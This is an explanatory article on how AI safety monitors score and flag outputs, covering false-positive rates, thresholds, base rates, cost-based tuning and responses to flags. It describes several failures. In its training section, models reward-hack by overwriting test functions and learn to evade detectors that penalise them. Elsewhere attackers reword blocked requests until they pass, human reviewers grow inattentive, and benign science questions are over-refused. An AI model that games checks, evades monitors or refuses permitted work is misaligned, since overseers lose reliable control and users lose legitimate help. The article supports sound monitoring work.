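# What to do with outputs a safety monitor flags: false positives, discarding, and training on the detector

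## What a safety monitor does and what can follow a flag

A safety monitor is a program that scores an AI model's outputs and flags the ones that look harmful or dishonest. Companies run monitors on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not reliable enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as Google DeepMind's reason for adding monitors. But monitors also make mistakes, so whoever runs one has to decide what to do with a flagged output, knowing the flag may be wrong.

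Suppose a biology student asks a chat assistant how the influenza virus gets into a human cell, and the assistant gives the textbook account. A detector, meaning anything that scores how likely an output is to be bad, gives this answer 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company's threshold is 0.80, so the answer is flagged, although nothing in it is dangerous.

The student is invented, but the situation is common. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 posted screenshots of trouble with questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Particular words seem to explain much of this trouble. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 500 common health questions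 to the same model in June, and its safety filter diverted 243 of them. The words most associated with a diversion included "survive", "cancer" and "cured".

### How an output gets its score

Three kinds of detector are common. The first is a separate classifier, a second model that is usually smaller than the assistant and is trained on labelled examples of harmful and acceptable text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier reads the question and answer together and rescores the answer as the assistant writes it, so it can stop the answer in the middle of a paragraph.

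A probe is a far smaller classifier that works on the assistant's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes to produce each word, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The weakness of probes is that they can generalise poorly. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

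An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade another model's output. A developer can change the grading criteria by rewriting the prompt, with no new training, but each verdict requires a full run of a language model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave their judge a description of the task and a general description of cheating, and had it return a grade from 0 to 10.

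Developers often chain detectors. In the production version of Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score is a weighted sum of their scores. A false alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to the classifier, so the probe can have a much lower threshold than a detector whose flags lead straight to a refusal.

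### From score to flag

The monitor compares an output's score, s, with a threshold, τ. It flags the output if s > τ and lets it pass otherwise. Some papers reverse the scale. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm when the score drops below the threshold, so it helps to check the direction before comparing two thresholds.

A monitor that rescores an answer as it grows will flag it if the score crosses the threshold even once, so a long harmless answer has more chances to be flagged than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag on its own.

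To see how the errors are counted, suppose the monitor screens 1,000 answers to biology questions in a day and experts later check every one by hand. The numbers are made up.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The standard terms can all be read off this table:

- A false positive is an acceptable output that the monitor flags. There are 19, and the student's answer is one of them. Statisticians call this a type I error.
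- A false negative is a bad output that the monitor lets through, a type II error. There are 10.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor flags: 19 out of 950, or 2%.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%. The missing 20% is the false-negative rate.
- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
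- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad: 40 out of 59, or about 68%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This monitor wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable answers, yet about a third of its flags are mistakes, and that fraction grows as bad outputs become rarer.

If the company lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, the monitor might flag 47 of the 50 bad answers and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. Recall rises to 94%, but the FPR rises to 10%. If the company instead raises the threshold to 0.95, the monitor might flag 25 bad answers and 2 acceptable ones, which spares the student but misses half of the bad answers. If the detector stays the same, lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, because every output above the old threshold is also above the new one.

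Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a real example of this trade-off in Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer. A language model checks the riskier commands in two stages. The first stage, which is instructed to err towards blocking, had an FPR of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real dangerous ones. The second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags more carefully. It can only remove flags, so it acts much like a higher threshold. With both stages, the FPR fell to 0.4% and the share of missed dangerous actions rose to 17%. Because the set has only 52 dangerous actions, missing one more or one fewer changes that share by about two percentage points.

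Many developers choose an acceptable false-positive rate and set the threshold that produces it on a pool of harmless traffic. Wong and colleagues used 5% for most of their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

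An FPR set this way holds only for the traffic used to set it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts drawn from another public collection and filtered the same way. The biology student may also be more likely to be wrongly flagged than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same flag rate on WildChat.

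The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags (5.9% in the table). Companies can measure it without checking anything by hand, and people sometimes mistake it for an FPR. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as the share of all queries their final system flagged, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The mistake matters little here because, when bad queries are rare, the FPR cannot be much higher than the flag rate.

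A company can also reduce the trade-off between catching harmful outputs and flagging acceptable ones by building a better detector. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with a "safety margin", a band of almost certainly benign requests that the classifier would catch anyway. This is over-flagging, which means flagging acceptable outputs often enough to make a system less useful. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology diversions by about 85% in its own tests. According to Anthropic, the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content.

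### What can happen to the student's answer

The mildest response is to log the flag and show the answer anyway. The student notices nothing, and a wrong flag uses only a little storage and perhaps an analyst's time. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they ran their final system for a month on live traffic in "shadow" mode, which records what a monitor would have done without letting it act. Logging alone doesn't prevent harm, because the student would still receive a dangerous answer.

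The company can send the answer to a human reviewer. False flags then waste the reviewer's time, and the student's too if the answer is held until the review is done. They can also make the reviewer less attentive, which harms people who rely on the reviewer to catch real problems. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked its users to approve commands one by one, and they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic says that people in this position stop looking closely at what they approve.

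Blocking the output leaves the student with a refusal or half an answer to a fair question, and the company with a frustrated customer. The student may also have to pay for the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company bills for requests its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

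Another option is for the assistant to write a second answer, which the student sees if it scores below the threshold. If an unlucky phrase caused the first flag, this adds some computing and a short delay. If the topic itself raises the score, every new answer will be flagged too. Claude Code uses a similar method, in which the agent learns why the monitor denied its command and tries another approach. A wrong flag there usually leads to one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand.

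Rerouting means that a different, usually weaker, model answers the flagged request. Fable 5 sends flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The weaker model may answer a student's question about influenza just as well, but a professional virologist loses more from the switch. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the earlier message can then trigger the classifier again.

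All this assumes that the student can see what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 handled requests about cutting-edge AI development differently from biology requests, giving a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Someone flagged by mistake under such a policy gets a worse answer but has no reason to complain or try another tool, so the company hears less about its errors. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of these requests among those that should trigger a visible switch to another model.

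### The same flag during training

A developer can also run the detector while training the assistant. The possible responses to a flag are then different, and they depend on how reinforcement learning works. Roughly, the model produces an output for a training task, called a rollout, and a scoring rule assigns it a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. Wong and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, 16 at a time. If four of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the four are 0.75 above average and the other twelve are 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine how much the update raises or lowers each answer's probability. Each update changes the model only a little, but training repeats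 this step hundreds of times.

The update depends only on the reward. If a model can get a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking, training will make that more likely too. In Wong and colleagues' coding tasks, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code, and on their standard set of problems it learned to do so in every run without a monitor.

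Now suppose the influenza answer is a training rollout and the detector again wrongly flags it. The developer can drop it from the update, which is called screening, and the model is then neither rewarded nor punished for it. No user is waiting for the answer. But the developer wastes the compute used to generate a good example, and if the detector repeatedly flags virology, the model gets less practice at it.

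The developer can instead subtract a penalty from the rollout's reward, either a fixed amount for every flag or one that grows with the detector's score. If a correct answer is flagged, a large enough penalty teaches the model to avoid giving it, and later students get vaguer answers or refusals even when no monitor is running. Because anything that lowers the score now raises the reward, the model may also learn evasion, a change that lowers the score while the bad behaviour stays. Wong and colleagues saw this happen with both probes and LLM judges.

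Finally, the developer can keep a detector out of training, run it on the finished model's outputs, and reject the whole model if the result is bad enough. Because the model never trained against this held-out detector, its results are still informative. A false positive here means discarding a sound model and wasting an entire training run, which gives the developer a strong motive to look for reasons to dismiss the alarm, even when it is correct.

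## Working out what false positives cost

What wrong flags cost a company depends on how many there are and how much damage each one does. The company then has to weigh that against the harm from the bad outputs it would otherwise miss. The calculation goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit to count: messages, conversations, users or an agent's actions.
2. Estimate the base rate in that unit.
3. Measure the FPR on real traffic.
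4. Combine both with recall to get precision.
5. Set the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error.

### The unit

The base rate of a problem depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. The share of users is higher because each user sends many messages, any of which might show these signs. With these figures, combining the per-user base rate with a per-message false positive rate overstates precision by up to a factor of seven.

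The sensible unit is usually whatever the company acts on, such as replies if it blocks replies or accounts if it suspends accounts. This fails when no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, and a monitor can only catch those by scoring whole conversations.

The choice matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of actions on one task. If the FPR per action is f, an acceptable action escapes a wrong flag with probability 1 − f. If errors are independent, all n actions escape with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a task of 200 actions:

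| FPR per action | Average wrong flags per task | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |

The middle row uses the FPR that Anthropic measured for auto mode in Claude Code. More than half of such tasks would be wrongly flagged at least once, and Anthropic accepts that ending the session each time would be a serious usability problem. A developer who wanted no more than a 5% chance of a wrong flag in 200 actions would need an FPR of about 0.026% per action.

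Real sessions are probably less affected than the table suggests. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, correct or not. If 0.4% of checked actions are wrongly flagged, wrong flags alone would affect 10% of sessions with about 26 checked actions each. Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check.

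Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the classifier repeatedly misjudges actions in one unusual project, the wrong flags are concentrated in a few sessions. The average number per task stays the same, but fewer tasks have any. With independent errors at 0.4%, three given actions would all be wrongly flagged about once in 16 million times. So if a user reaches auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row because of wrong flags, the errors almost certainly share a cause.

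### The base rate

Checking a random sample by hand is a poor way to estimate the base rate of a rare problem. If 1 output in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs.

A cheaper way is to work backwards from the flag rate. Call the base rate b, recall r and the FPR f. The monitor flags a share r of the bad outputs and a share f of the rest, so

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f

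and therefore

b = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

In the earlier example of 1,000 biology answers, the flag rate was 5.9%, recall was 80% and the FPR was 2%, which gives the correct base rate of (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 5%. But suppose the true base rate is 0.01%, recall is 95% and the FPR is 1%. The flag rate is then 1.0094%, and nearly all the flags are wrong. If the company thinks its FPR is 0.99% when it is really 1%, its estimate of the base rate will be about twice the true one. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its mental-health figures.

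SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1 in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. This alert rate gives only a rough idea of the base rate, because it leaves out anything the monitor missed and includes many alerts from staff deliberately testing the system.

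### Measuring the false-positive rate

The sample should come from real traffic. Developers often test on examples chosen for difficulty, and OpenAI says that error rates on its hard test conversations do not represent average use. When bad outputs are rare, almost all outputs in a random sample of traffic are acceptable, so the company can run the monitor on the whole sample and check only the flagged outputs by hand. The number of wrong flags divided by the sample size is then very close to the FPR.

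To measure the false positive rate, someone has to decide which flags are wrong. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses in serious mental-health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree that often about borderline cases, the measured rate depends partly on which expert checked the flags.

Sample size is the other difficulty. Suppose the monitor flags none of n acceptable outputs. The true FPR may still be above zero, because a monitor with an FPR of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of producing no flags in that sample. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

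(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the left side is close to e^(−nf), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so f ≈ 3/n. With 100 clean samples, the company can only say that the FPR is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 samples with no flags, and more if any flags appear.

Research papers often estimate the false positive rate (FPR) from far fewer honest examples. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of an open model to cheat on coding tasks and tested how many of the cheats LLM judges would catch. They set each judge's threshold at a 2% FPR, using 187 honestly solved episodes from one benchmark and 596 from another. That is about four flags in 187, which is compatible with a true FPR of about 0.6% to 5.4%, and twelve in 596, which is compatible with about 1.0% to 3.5%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because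 three models attempted the same tasks, so one task that confuses the judge could account for three of the four flags.

This weakens the paper's absolute numbers more than its main comparison. On the smaller benchmark, one judge that could not see the models' reasoning caught 86% of the original model's cheats and 61% of those by models first trained to follow a written set of rules. The judge used the same threshold for both, so a misplaced threshold would not by itself explain the gap. But both percentages could be quite different at an actual false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

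Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate for auto mode is firmer because it comes from 10,000 actions. That is about 40 flags, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. Over 200 independent actions, the chance of at least one wrong flag still ranges from 44% to 66%. All the actions came from Anthropic's own employees, so the rate may not hold for customers who work differently, and a larger sample of employees' actions wouldn't fix that.

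A developer can account for this uncertainty by choosing a threshold that keeps the upper bound on the FPR, not just the measured rate, below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests several ways of calibrating an alarm for mistakes in step-by-step maths solutions. Across ten runs, the methods designed to keep false alarms under a limit with high confidence did so, except for one, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on a Mistral model.

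### Precision

With a base rate, a recall and an FPR, precision follows by counting. Out of N outputs, b × N are bad and the monitor flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are acceptable and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company produces 10 million outputs a day, 1 in 10,000 is bad, and its monitor has a recall of 95%. The monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 bad outputs.

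| FPR | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

When 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of acceptable outputs and 95% of bad ones is wrong in more than 99% of its flags. Better recall hardly helps. If the monitor caught every bad output at the same FPR of 1%, precision would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. Roughly half the flags are wrong when the FPR equals the base rate times recall, so this monitor would need an FPR of about 1 in 10,000 for half its flags to be right.

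People tend to guess much higher, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two attempted intrusions, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusive record, it would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any system could achieve that rate while still detecting most intrusions.

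Axelsson also thought that precision could matter more than the number of alarms. Records come in groups, so he counted ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that nobody would still care when the alarm went off. He stated this as his own belief and did not test it.

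A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the first row of the table, a random output has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being bad, while a flagged one has nearly a 1-in-100 chance, about 94 times as high. That is easily high enough for deciding which conversations to log, but probably far too low for suspending accounts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. It proposes rules based on waiting time, so that the response does not have to be immediate.

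### When the errors cluster

An average FPR can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose biology makes up 1% of a company's traffic, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of acceptable biology answers and 0.05% of everything else. The average FPR is only 0.1%, but a biologist who asks 20 biology questions in a day has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag, while someone who asks 20 questions about cooking has a 1% chance.

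*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme case. One of its detectors flags any example that lies too far from its training data, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR on benign Swahili text was 98.4%. If Swahili were 0.1% of a company's traffic, this failure would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average FPR, but almost every Swahili speaker would get flagged. Adding 20 benign Swahili examples to the training data brought the rate down to 7.6%, with little change in how much misbehaviour the detector caught overall. So a cluster can take little data to fix once someone has found it, although 7.6% is still far too high for most uses.

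The company has to measure the FPR separately for each group, and the 3/n bound applies to each one. To show that the FPR on biology is below 0.05%, it needs about 6,000 acceptable biology answers with no flags. If biology is 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 600,000 outputs to include that many, so it makes more sense to sample biology directly.

False positives can cluster in one field without any defect in the detector. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology answers is bad, compared with 1 in 100,000 elsewhere, and recall is 95% in both. With the FPRs above, precision is about 1.9% both for biology and for everything else. A flagged biology answer is then about as likely to be bad as a flagged cooking answer, even though biologists are wrongly flagged 100 times as often. Lowering the FPR for biology would mean letting through outputs as suspicious as those the monitor stops elsewhere.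 Whether the higher rate of wrong flags is fair to biologists is a separate question. The harm to them probably grows faster than the number of flags, since a virologist may give up on the product after the tenth wrong flag in a week.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a particular output is bad. If the company intervenes and the output was acceptable, it pays C_false. If it does nothing and the output was bad, it pays C_miss. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

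p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a bad output does 99 times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one, the company should block any output with more than a 1% chance of being bad. At that ratio, the policy is correct even if most of the outputs it blocks are acceptable.

The standard source for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which requires all costs to be measured from the same baseline. C_false is the extra cost of intervening on an acceptable output compared with leaving it alone, and C_miss is the extra cost of leaving a bad output alone compared with intervening. Suppose a human review costs $20 and prevents $50 of harm when the output is bad. The review costs $20 whether or not the output is bad, so C_false is $20, C_miss is $50 − $20 = $30, and the threshold is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. Using the full $50 as C_miss would lower the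 threshold to 29% and lead to too many reviews. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known dataset of bank loans, whose published costs made refusing a good customer more expensive than refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

The loss from a wrong decision also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. On those figures, it should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't use the same threshold for weapons instructions and rude jokes.

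The rule requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. The influenza answer from the previous section scored 0.83. Suppose half the outputs in the detector's training set were bad, and that in such a set 83% of the outputs with this score are bad. The odds that the answer is bad are then 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. In live traffic where 1 output in 10,000 is bad, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this answer fall to about 1 to 2,000. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, which assumes that only the base rate has changed. To reach a 1% probability in this traffic, an output would need a score of about 0.99.

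If nobody trusts the scores as probabilities, the company can compare thresholds by counting errors. On the 1,000 biology answers, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 15 more bad answers and adds 17 wrong flags. Lowering it again to 0.60 catches only 7 more bad answers and adds another 76 wrong flags. So 0.80 is the best of the three if a miss is between about 1.1 and 11 times as bad as a wrong flag.

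That range depends on the base rate, which was 5%. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that base rates and costs affect the best decision only through one ratio: the base rate times the cost of a miss, divided by the share of acceptable outputs times the cost of a wrong flag. If bad answers fall to 1 in 10,000 and the detector's recall and FPR stay the same, 0.80 is the best threshold only if a miss is between about 600 and 5,700 times as costly as a wrong flag. A company that copies a threshold from a test set with many bad examples is in effect assuming a much higher cost for misses than it may realise.

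### Why people disagree about the costs

C_miss is the hardest number to defend. It is the chance that a bad output leads to harm that would not have happened anyway, multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a wrong block costs $1 and the harm is an attack costing $10 billion. If one dangerous output in a million leads to such an attack, C_miss is $10,000 and the company should block anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. If only one in a billion does, C_miss is $10 and the threshold rises to 9%. These figures are invented, but little data exists to rule out either rate, and a reasonable person could defend both policies. The two errors also harm different people, since wrong blocks affect users, while the victims of an attack may never have used the product.

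C_false depends on what happens after the flag, but it can at least be measured. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studies monitors that flag a step in a model's reasoning, after which a tag in the text prompts the model to reconsider. Reconsidering can fix a wrong solution, but after a wrong flag it can spoil a sound one. For Llama-3.1-8B, wrong flags lowered accuracy on sound reasoning by 13.0 percentage points with a passive tag and 22.8 points with one that made the model actively rethink. To break even, the monitor had to be right in 56.0% or 58.9% of its flags, depending on the tag. For another model, a monitor could be wrong in more than 70% of its flags and still improve accuracy, so the same monitor could help one model and harm the other.

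Break-even precision is an average over all flags, so it can show that a monitor is better than no monitor, but not that the threshold is right. In the table of 10 million outputs, an FPR of 1% means about 105 wrong flags for every correct one, so blocking is worthwhile overall if a miss does more harm than 105 wrong blocks. But the cost rule also has to hold for outputs that only just pass the threshold, because they are less likely to be bad than the average flagged output and blocking them may do more harm than good.

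People can also agree on every number and still disagree about what to compare the monitor with. Anthropic calls auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve each command. Experiments can partly show how many people are that careful. Anthropic later slipped a clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

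## Choosing what happens to a flagged output in use

How much a wrong flag hurts a user depends largely on what the company does next. Users don't notice an extra line in a log, but a refusal can leave them with nothing useful. A mild response lets the company set a lower threshold for flagging and catch more bad outputs, although it usually prevents less of their harm. The responses below start with the one that hurts a wrongly flagged user least.

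### Logging the flag

Anthropic silently logs flags on much of its traffic using a technique called self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still cached, so the check takes little extra computation. Users don't see the assessment, and Business Today reports that it can't block anything; separate real-time safeguards still do that.

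Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, also a prompted model. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with another detector, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking. A company with 10 million conversations a day, nearly all harmless, would wrongly block about 100,000 of them. If the company only logs the flags, it can wait for more evidence before it acts against anyone.

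That evidence can come from adding up flags. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and staff review only accounts with at least five flags. If errors are independent, a harmless account has about a 0.34% chance of reaching five, so staff would review about 340 harmless accounts a day instead of 100,000 wrong flags. An account with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 16 correct flags, so staff would almost certainly see it.

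The weak point is the assumption that wrong flags are independent. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of a virologist's conversations and she has 20 a day, she has a 37% chance of reaching five flags on any given day. A fixed limit also catches every large customer, since 10,000 harmless conversations produce about 100 wrong flags. The company would have to adjust the limit for volume or count only high-priority flags.

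Logging a flagged output without blocking it also keeps attackers from learning that they were flagged. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time would only have cut their success rate from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it passes. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer will have it before anybody reads the log. Logging therefore works much better against misuse that builds up over many requests, such as a fraud operation, than against a single request for a weapon design.

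Faster review can limit the damage. AiNews describes a system at OpenAI that runs the full record of each internal agent session through GPT-5.4 Thinking and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. That may be soon enough to change a leaked password, but it is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

Wrong flags in a log can also compromise the user's privacy. Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation, so a stranger might read an innocent person's chat.

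Companies also use logging to find out whether they can safely start blocking. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) describes this practice for web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites. Security teams usually start by only logging, and gradually learn which rules they can trust to block. Once a rule blocks a request, a traditional firewall stops evaluating it, so the team no longer learns what the remaining rules would have done. Cloudflare, which sells an alternative, runs every detection on every request and decides separately what action to take. Someone running a language-model monitor can similarly log what a new threshold would flag while the existing threshold does the blocking.

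Logs also let a company search later for problems it didn't know about at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened.

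### Sending the flag to a person

Human review makes sense when both kinds of error are expensive. Suppose wrongly suspending an account costs $500, leaving a harmful account open costs $5,000, and a review costs $20 and always gives the right answer. If p is the chance that the account is harmful, the expected cost is $5,000 × p for doing nothing and $500 × (1 − p) for immediate suspension. Review is cheapest when p is between 0.4% and 96%. But if the decision concerns one chat answer, and wrongly refusing it costs $1, refusing is always cheaper than a $20 review.

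The volume of flags also limits review. In the earlier example of 10 million outputs a day, an FPR of 0.1% produced about 11,000 flags. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 46 people a full day.

Knowing where flagged outputs came from can remove most of the work of reviewing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message in those chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential dual use.

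Setting aside the red-teaming is the weak step here. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them access. Staff read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning there either, but by the 3/n rule, a clean sample of 30 only means that the share of bad transcripts is probably below about 10%.

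All of this assumes that reviewers pay attention. Axelsson believed that people would stop caring about an alarm that was nearly always false. In a later Anthropic study, paid testers each faced one dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The block rate of Claude Code's auto mode didn't fall as sessions got longer.

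This fits Axelsson's prediction, although it doesn't show that false alarms were the cause. Testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been tired, or may have clicked faster from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Even the early figure of 17% is low, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

Data from real users suggest the same. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer, or they may have more reason to disagree with them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off some of the checks, either by using the mode that skips permission prompts or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer).

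Inattention greatly reduces the value of review. If the reviewer in the $20 account review catches only 13.6% of harmful accounts, the testers' overall rate, and never suspends a good one, review is the cheapest option only when p is between about 3% and 10%. Below that range it is cheapest to do nothing, and above it to suspend the account without review. Real reviewers may do much better than the testers. A company can check by copying the experiment and occasionally adding a known bad case to the queue.

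The company can also choose who reviews flagged outputs. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a system that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. When the system detects suspicious patterns across several requests, it opens a case, and the customer's own security team reads the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic doesn't see the conversations. The customer's staff may recognise a legitimate project that would puzzle an outsider, which should make wrong flags easier to clear. But a customer may be reluctant to report its own employees.

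### Stopping an action while the agent continues

A monitor for an agent can reject one action without ending the task. Auto mode in Claude Code works this way, and each denial comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A wrong flag usually only makes the agent retry, so auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% is tolerable even on long tasks, where at least one wrong flag is likely.

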